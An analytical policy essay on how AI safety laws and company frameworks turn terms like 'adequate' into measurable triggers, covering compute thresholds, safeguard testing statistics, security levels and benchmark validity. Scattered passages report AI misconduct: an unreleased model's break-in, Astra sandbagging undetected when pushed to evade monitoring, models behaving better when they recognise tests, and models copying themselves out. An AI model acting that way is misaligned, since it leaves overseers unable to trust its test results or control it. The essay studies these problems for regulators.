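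Anthropic watches for automated AI research because automation could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Its policy defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81, not by 18. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Sustained for a full year, that speed-up would multiply effective compute by 9^5, or about 59,000. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's trigger long before it met OpenAI's.

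On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

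METR's estimate doesn't quite match the policy's trigger, though it sounds like an observed doubling. Anthropic's trigger concerns capabilities as a whole, and models may be improving more slowly on tasks with unclear goals. The policy's baseline is also the fastest rate of progress sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, which may not be the baseline METR used. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

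A trigger that uses the word "expect" can apply before the danger arrives. In an invented example, a capability index normally rises 14 points a year, so a doubled rate is 28. Over six quarters, the index rises at annual rates of 18, 21, 24, 28, 32 and 37 points. The four-quarter average doesn't reach 28 until the end of the sixth quarter. A company that extrapolated the trend after the third quarter could have acted nine months earlier.

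The same word makes the trigger harder to enforce. The policy doesn't say how confident Anthropic must be or how soon it must expect the doubling. One executive might act on a 30 percent chance within two years and another only on a 90 percent chance within six months, and both would be applying the policy honestly. The trigger is therefore crossed when the decision makers start to expect the doubling. METR's criticism of the August report matters because, if the report underestimated the acceleration, Anthropic may also have formed its expectation too late.

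A drafter could keep the early warning by specifying a probability and a time period, for example "at least a 50 percent chance of a doubled rate within 12 months". The company would record its forecast every quarter and give an outside evaluator the data behind it. The forecast would still be a judgment, but others could later check it against what happened.

### Whether capability triggers work better than compute

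Capability triggers are clearly better than compute thresholds for deciding which precautions a model needs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models were rated Critical for cyber and High for biology, but only Astra was rated High for self-improvement. A compute total could not have shown which of these dangers each model posed. A capability trigger also covers a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, provided someone tests the model.

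However, OpenAI had to build Astra to learn what it could do, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training. Testing can also be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the model behind the break-in was below that level. This is a reason to follow Heim and Koessler's proposal and use compute to trigger security measures early, before test results determine the other safeguards.

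Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of its research ability. To decide whether it could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who know the work well but have a stake in the answer. None believed that better tools could let the model replace such a researcher within three months.

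Capable models may be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. The overview contains no evidence that Astra did this unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the model could have hidden it. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should overcome this problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

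### How Anthropic rewrote its research trigger

Developers can also change triggers as their models approach them. The history of Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it is to tell honest correction from convenience:

- In October 2024, the company added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.
- In March 2025, it split this into two levels, fully automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress.
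- On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".
- Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research.
- In April, it specified that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.
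- In July, it added that AI assistance would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed.

Anthropic made the July change because steady progress might simply continue, while the trigger was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI doubles the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, the two effects cancel out and the threshold isn't met. The weakness is that the pace could double as soon as the shortage ended, with no change in the models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

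Anthropic gave a broader justification for the February rewrite, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of those recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

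The change did not remove every duty linked to entry-level research. The old threshold required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The new policy covers that risk under a separate trigger, for models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. But the company dropped the old threshold two weeks after struggling to show that its model was below it, so it can't expect outsiders to accept without evidence that the two events were unrelated.

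OpenAI has made similar changes. In 2025 it removed the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises this because the levels had helped people see how far a model was from danger. In August 2026, with Astra near or over the Critical threshold, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

Freezing the wording would be worse, because several of these revisions fixed ambiguities. A law could instead require a developer to publish each change before it takes effect, apply the old wording to any model already in testing, and report how its latest models would rate under both versions.

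## Judging whether safeguards are adequate

Capability triggers determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Most laws and codes set that standard with words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "reasonable".

Courts have long experience with "reasonable". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. In 1947 the same judge, Learned Hand, put this reasoning into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

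B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If a filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it prevents $5 million of expected loss. A developer that left it out would be negligent even if no competitor used one.

Nobody can measure those two probabilities well, and courts apply the formula only after the damage has occurred. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require developers to produce evidence earlier, but the required evidence differs.

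### The Code's acceptance process

In the Code's glossary, "appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. That sets no level of safety. The safety chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy by one of its vice-chairs, therefore adds a procedure:

1. The developer defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be above the model's current level. For risks other than the four named ones, the developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit.
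2. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one.
3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
4. It adds a safety margin for later improvements in the model, for tests that missed some of its abilities, and for safeguards that attackers might get around.
5. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Only then may it proceed.
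6. If a risk is not acceptable, it withholds or restricts the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The size of the margin can decide whether a model passes. A developer might accept at most three successful misuses a year and expect 200 serious attempts. If its safeguards are estimated to stop 99 percent of attempts, two would succeed and the model would pass. A margin of one percentage point lowers that estimate to 98 percent, so four would succeed and the model would fail. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure.

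CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers can't freely adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release, because they have to define the tiers in advance. But a developer can revise its framework, provided it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A developer could therefore still move a tier to fit a new model, though having to record the change may discourage it.

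By the time it releases a model, the developer normally has to give the AI Office a report with a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards, includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a developer might write that its justification fails if someone publishes a reliable way around its filters. Officials can check whether that has happened, and if it has, the developer has to update the report. The Commission can also request information, examine models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

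### Models as safe as an earlier one

The Code lets a developer skip independent outside testing, the six-monthly report updates and the public summary of its report if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer has to show that the new model creates no materially different route to the harm and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The new model's benchmark scores, both general and specific to the risk, must also be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

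Sampling error makes that last condition hard to meet. Suppose the reference model answers 150 of 250 dangerous-knowledge questions correctly and the new model answers 145 of another 250. The new model scores two points lower, but with samples of this size its true score could plausibly be six points higher than the reference model's. Under the Code, developers are to allow for such errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which in practice means using more questions or requiring a clearly lower score.

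The reference model may be poorly understood. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the acceptance process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers may also disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The Code's wording doesn't clearly prevent a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next. Five gains of two points each, for example, would add up to ten points. An inspector should ask for a comparison with the first reference model in the chain as well as the latest one.

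*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents this clause as one way the Code focuses on frontier models. The clause lets evaluators spend their time on models that might do something new.

### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute sets no minimum level of adequacy.

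A developer that promises 100 hours of outside testing and arranges 60 has therefore broken the law, but one that keeps a promise of ten hours has not. A promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break, so developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk and compliance does limit what they can claim. If a developer announced that its filters stop 99.9 percent of attacks, the Attorney General could compare the claim with the company's test records. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

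The developer can also change its promises. It must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it can do so after the change takes effect. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with this duty. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

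| Operative words | What a regulator can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: tiers that "are measurable" | Whether each tier has a measure, and whether one is above the model's results | Whether the tiers are in the right places |
| EU Code: a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" | Whether the developer covered each uncertainty the Code lists | How large the margin should be |
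| EU Code: safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Test records, and the testers' skill, time and access | How much resistance is sufficient |
| EU Code: "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | The attackers the developer named and the measures it installed | Which attackers to expect |
| SB 53: "implement, comply with" | The company's conduct against its published promises | What a vague promise required |
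| SB 53: "adequacy of mitigations" | Whether the review took place as the framework describes | Nearly everything about adequacy |

California officials may have trouble checking even the items in the middle column. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that SB 53 doesn't specify which attackers security must withstand or require red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

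The state has begun to build the missing expertise. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the verifiers as having enough technical expertise to review models objectively. Better auditors will help only if developers use them, and SB 53 merely requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment.

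SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that follows its framework can still face other claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. It alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the company deliberately removed protections from models during experiments.

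### Counting failed attacks

Testers can produce evidence by trying to misuse the model and counting how often they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, sets out a sequence for developers to follow in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking after release, and then justifies its conclusion. Stating the requirement first matters because otherwise the developer could easily declare any test result sufficient.

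Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If n independent attempts to bypass a safeguard all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n for large n. A success rate above that bound would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. The bound is about 1 percent after 300 failed attempts and 0.1 percent after 3,000. One success in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

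If 1 percent of attempts at misuse succeeded, a million attempts would produce 10,000 successes. The true number could be much smaller, since 1 percent is only the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well. To lower the bound to ten successes per million attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The rate applies only to attempts at misuse, so if a million requests from ordinary use included 100 such attempts, 1 percent would mean one success.

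The result also depends on how many times a person tries. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers violate the assumptions behind the bound. They learn from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to succeed, and they can share a method that works. A method that testers never tried might then succeed nearly every time for everyone who copies it. Test attempts are often not independent either. If 300 attempts are variations on ten basic approaches, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts, for which the upper bound is 26 percent.

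A count of failures is still useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same attempts, or for noticing that an update has broken something. When attackers adapt, a better measure is how much skilled work they need to find a method that succeeds reliably. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how the institute's expert testers looked for a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase.

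That is a large improvement, but the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Specialists also needed seven hours, which does not directly indicate how long a novice would take or how many attackers would give up sooner.

### Security levels

A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its filters, so evidence about misuse is of little use unless the developer also keeps the parameters secure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each is likely to stop.

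| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One capable individual | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable individual | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people with the resources of a leading state | Years | Up to $1 billion |

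The EU Code takes much the same approach. Each developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security should withstand. These must include outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly RAND's third level. The goal must also cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. It covers foreign intelligence services only if they count as "other expected threat actors", and the developer makes that judgment first.

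Specifying which attacker the safeguards must stop makes "adequate" much more precise, but a full test would take as much work as the attack itself. If a developer hires three people to attack its systems for two weeks, the test takes six person-weeks. An attack by ten professionals over three months would take about 130 person-weeks. If the testers fail to break in, that is therefore better evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker at the second level than one at the third.

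The Code partly makes up for this with measures that an inspector can check, such as a register of every device that stores the parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures are easier to verify than the goal itself, but a careful attacker could still steal the model from a company that had adopted all of them.

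The levels also get harder to meet over time, because they describe attackers by people, time and money, and an attacker with a capable AI model can do more with each. A defence that withstood ten professionals in 2024 might not withstand ten equally skilled people in late 2026, even though the developer's stated goal hasn't changed.

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This makes sense when stealing the model would give an attacker nothing new. But a model may be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, so the comparison should cover the skills that matter for each risk.

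### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and railways use them. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which result supports which conclusion. A developer's case against biological misuse might rest on four:

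- Getting around the safeguards takes more effort than most attackers will make.
- The developer will notice and close a new way around them within days.
- Thieves at the stated security level can't copy the parameters.
- The tests found nearly everything the model could do to help an attacker.

If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each of four independent claims, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, so the overall case can be fairly weak even when each finding is reassuring.

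*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at the UK institute helped write, connects test results to risk. A hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards. It estimates risk by putting the result into a model of how many people would make that effort and how much the AI would help them, and it keeps updating the estimate after release.

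A simplified example shows why updating matters. Say 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for an attack, and its full help would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model adds one expected attack a year. If the effort of getting past the safeguards deters all but 20 of these people, the model adds 0.02. When someone publishes a working bypass, all 1,000 can get full help until the developer fixes it. A four-day delay adds about 0.01 expected attacks, and a three-month delay adds about 0.25. In this example, the speed of repair matters more than a modest improvement in the original filter, and a test before release would not measure that speed.

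The report that the EU Code requires comes close to a safety case, because it must justify accepting the risks and identify what would undermine that justification. SB 53 requires only summaries of the developer's assessments and results.

But the developer writes the argument and may start from the conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), on the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew in 2006, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A regulator should have someone argue the opposite case, with enough access to run new tests.

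### Whether adequacy should be a number

Supporters of numerical tests argue that a duty without a number is hard to enforce. Two experts can disagree indefinitely about whether a filter is "sufficiently robust". If a rule allows no more than one successful bypass in 300 attempts by an approved team, an inspector can repeat the test and a court can tell whether the developer passed. The developer also knows in advance what it has to do.

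Critics expect companies to meet the numerical target while neglecting the danger. A developer could tune its filters to the approved team's habits, or stop improving them once it passed. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A model that refuses every question about biology would also pass a misuse test perfectly, so any limit on successful misuse needs a second figure for how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. If scientists send 100,000 harmless questions a day, safeguards with a 2 percent error rate would block 2,000 of them.

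The FAR.AI talk argues that a single measure is harder to game when it serves a higher-level one. Under this approach, a developer that met the limit of one success in 300 but knew of a reliable way around its filters would still fail, because it couldn't honestly call the risk acceptable. This is better than using the number or the word "acceptable" alone, but it works only if the regulator is willing to reject a model that has passed the test. Starling's review found that examiners at the Federal Reserve preferred not to act, and examiners like that would probably accept the number. Failing the numerical test should therefore block a release automatically, while passing it should only entitle the developer to have its full argument considered.

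## Checking whether a measure still matches the legal term

A measure can drift away from the legal term it stands for without anyone noticing, because the number is as easy to apply as before. A regulator or a critic can check any criterion in seven steps:

1. Write down what the legal term means and which harm it is meant to prevent.
2. Measure the same model twice, using different testers or methods, and compare the results.
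3. Compare the measure with others that claim to capture the same thing, and with measures of different things.
4. Work out who gains from a high or low result and how they could get one.
5. Classify real models by the measure and by the best available alternative, and examine every disagreement.
6. Estimate what each kind of mistake costs and see whether the threshold should move.
7. List the harms covered by the term that no result could reveal.

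### Reliability and validity

The second and third steps come from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a measure is reliable and whether it is valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who received a score of 6 out of 100 from a statistical model one year and 96 the next. Teaching quality almost never changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else.

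Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table applies to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Aspect | Question | The 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes in 2023, less so now that leading models use roughly a hundred times as much |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | No, it omits data quality, better methods and the compute used to answer questions |
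| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Poorly for some models |
| Discriminant validity | Does it mostly track something else? | It partly tracks the developer's budget |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Yes for general test scores, much less for specific dangerous skills |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe? | Yes within one family of models, less well across companies |
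| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Developers gain a reason to stay just below it |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can be weak in one aspect and still be useful. But a hidden failure can do serious damage. Jacobs and Wallach cite a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, with the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of other equally sick patients, and only 18 percent of the patients the model selected were Black.

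Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if at least one is sound. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, and all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, two AI benchmarks may agree because the answers to both leaked into the training data.

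### What checks of AI benchmarks have found

Few benchmarks have passed this kind of examination. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53 percent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

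In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", ranked the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label.

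BBQ-accuracy, a popular test of bias, produced model rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark companies report for a new commercial model. If a law required developers to publish a bias score, the published score might therefore be another measure of reasoning.

Two safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because they rest on different but reasonable ideas of safety, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either is bad. But because of it, a law can't just require "a safety benchmark". The findings on capability support combining several tests into one general score, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do. They weaken the case for triggers that depend on a written test of one dangerous skill, since the test may mostly measure general ability.

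### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

A valid measure can stop being valid once people act on it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens, which need different remedies.

In the **regressional** case, every imperfect score contains some error, so picking the best score favors scores with lucky errors. Suppose a developer tests ten filters on 300 attacks each, and every filter has a true failure rate of 2 percent, or six attacks on average. The best of the ten will typically let through about three, so the developer will report a rate of 1 percent without having cheated. Testing the chosen filter again on new attacks removes the bias.

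**Extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that held in the original data breaks down outside that range. Compute thresholds may fail this way as reasoning training grows. American export controls had the same problem in the 1990s, when they defined supercomputers by theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The remedy is to recheck the relationship on current models and, if necessary, change the unit as well as the number.

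A mismatch is causal when a measure and the goal it stands for are correlated only because a third factor causes both, so improving the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. Training a model to give longer answers then makes them longer but no better. Similarly, a regulator that judged safety reports by their length would get longer reports from companies that were no better. Before rewarding a measure, a regulator should ask whether improving it would also advance the goal.

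In the **adversarial** case, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's manipulates the measure. A developer might stop a training run just below a threshold, much as banks keep their assets below a regulatory threshold, or make a model fail a test on purpose. The regulator can also create a harmful incentive. For example, a limit on successful misuse encourages developers to use filters that also block harmless questions. Hidden tests, random checks and a second measure that counters the first one's incentive help.

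How much harm this does depends on how wrong the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the real goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. A compute count can be very wrong about a few models, such as a small model trained on the outputs of a powerful one, and developers will build more of these models if the threshold is expensive to cross.

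### An error table for early 2025

The table below classifies six 2024 models by the EU threshold and by the benchmark index with GPT-4o as its reference model. Each compute figure is 6 × parameters × training tokens, with both counts taken from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10^25? | Index score | At least 0.99, like GPT-4o? |
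|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | −0.02 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10^23 | No | −0.17 | No |
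| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | −1.80 | No |

If the index is right, the compute threshold produces one false positive (Llama 3.1 405B), two false negatives (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) and three correct exclusions. A rule that covered none of the six models would have made two mistakes instead of three. Scores rise with compute within the Llama family, but the errors appear when comparing models from companies that use different methods.

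The DeepSeek entry depends on which parameters are counted, because the model has 671 billion but uses only 37 billion for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows the standard practice of counting only the parameters in use. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The company's hardware figures support the lower number. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at about 35 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from the outputs of another model, R1, and the EU would count the compute used to generate them. The total would reach the threshold only if generating them took twice as much compute as V3's own training, which is unlikely.

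The Qwen entry, 7.8 × 10^24, could be above the 10^25 threshold, since the Commission's 30 percent margin of error allows a value as high as 1.01 × 10^25.

The table can't show which measure is right, because the index is also a proxy. Changing the reference model changes the errors. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, Llama 3.1 405B passes, so compute classifies it correctly. With o1-preview as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both fail, so the two false negatives disappear.

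The scores are also uncertain. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded 82.9 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on the HumanEval programming test, while Meta reports 89.0. Using Meta's figure would raise the model's index score from 0.52 to about 0.64, still below GPT-4o's. In Meta's own tests, the model also scored below GPT-4o in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but by less than three percentage points each time. It would therefore not be absurd to regulate a model this close to the reference.

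We also can't estimate an error rate from these six models. They are in the table because their developers published parameter and token counts, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't do for their best models. Some of those models probably exceed both thresholds, so compute would look like a better measure in a full table. The AI Office could build that table, since it can require developers to supply the missing figures.

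### What each mistake costs

Counting errors doesn't show where the threshold should be, because missing a dangerous model and covering a harmless one don't cost the same. Let p be the probability that a model fits the legal term, N the cost of covering a model needlessly, and M the cost of missing one that fits. Covering the model is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M).

M should include only the harm that the law's duties would have prevented. If the duties would prevent half of an expected loss of $100 million, M is $50 million. If needless coverage costs $2 million, a model is worth covering when the chance that it fits the term is above 2/52, or about 4 percent.

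The next table uses these costs to decide whether to lower a threshold of 10^25. The numbers of models are invented.

| Compute | Models | Models that fit the term | Cost of covering them all | Cost of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 40 | 2 | $76 million | $100 million |
| 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 | 100 | 1 | $198 million | $50 million |

The threshold should move down to 3 × 10^24 but no further. If the law required only a short notice costing $50,000, covering the lower group would cost about $5 million. A threshold of 10^24 would then make sense, provided officials could use the notice to find the one model that mattered. The threshold should therefore be higher when the duties it triggers are more expensive.

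For catastrophic harm, M is very uncertain. If it could be anywhere from $5 million to $5 billion, the break-even probability ranges from 29 percent to 0.04 percent, so the formula gives little guidance on where to set the threshold. Using it still requires people to state their assumptions. Someone who wants a threshold of 10^26 has to believe that dangerous models below it are very rare, that the duties would prevent little harm, or that needless coverage is expensive. The Center for Data Innovation adds that covering too many ordinary models makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted, a drawback that is easy to overlook.

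### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which two papers from 2025 give reason to doubt. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues found that models covertly broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested, and gave evidence that the awareness itself caused the difference.

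Capability scores are open to the same doubt, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

The effect on safeguard tests can be large. Suppose a model helps with 1 percent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 5 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 percent of test requests, the measured rate is

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8 percent.

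If the model mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, the true rate is 4.8 percent. More test requests would only make the wrong figure more precise. The upper bound of 3/n after n failed attacks has the same weakness, because it accounts for chance in sampling but not for a model that behaves differently when the attackers are real.

The bias usually favours the developer, because a model looks safe when it behaves well in a safeguard test or performs poorly in a test of dangerous skills. An auditor can run the same test in an obvious form and a disguised one, and treat a gap between the results as a failure of reliability. Comparing test results with samples of real use after release gives better evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

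### What translation leaves out

Testing a single model can't reveal some harms. Suppose ten employers each use a hiring model that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the models make independent errors, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If the models share the same flaw, all ten employers reject the same 10 percent of qualified people. Qualified applicants get an average of one wrongful rejection each in both cases, so testing each model separately gives the same result.

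Hacker and colleagues call this a multi-model risk. They also describe risks that arise when a company builds a model into a large platform or a government agency builds one into its decisions. Their example of a platform risk is Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people on X without their consent. A threshold on training compute does not help identify any of these risks, because they come from how people connect and use the models.

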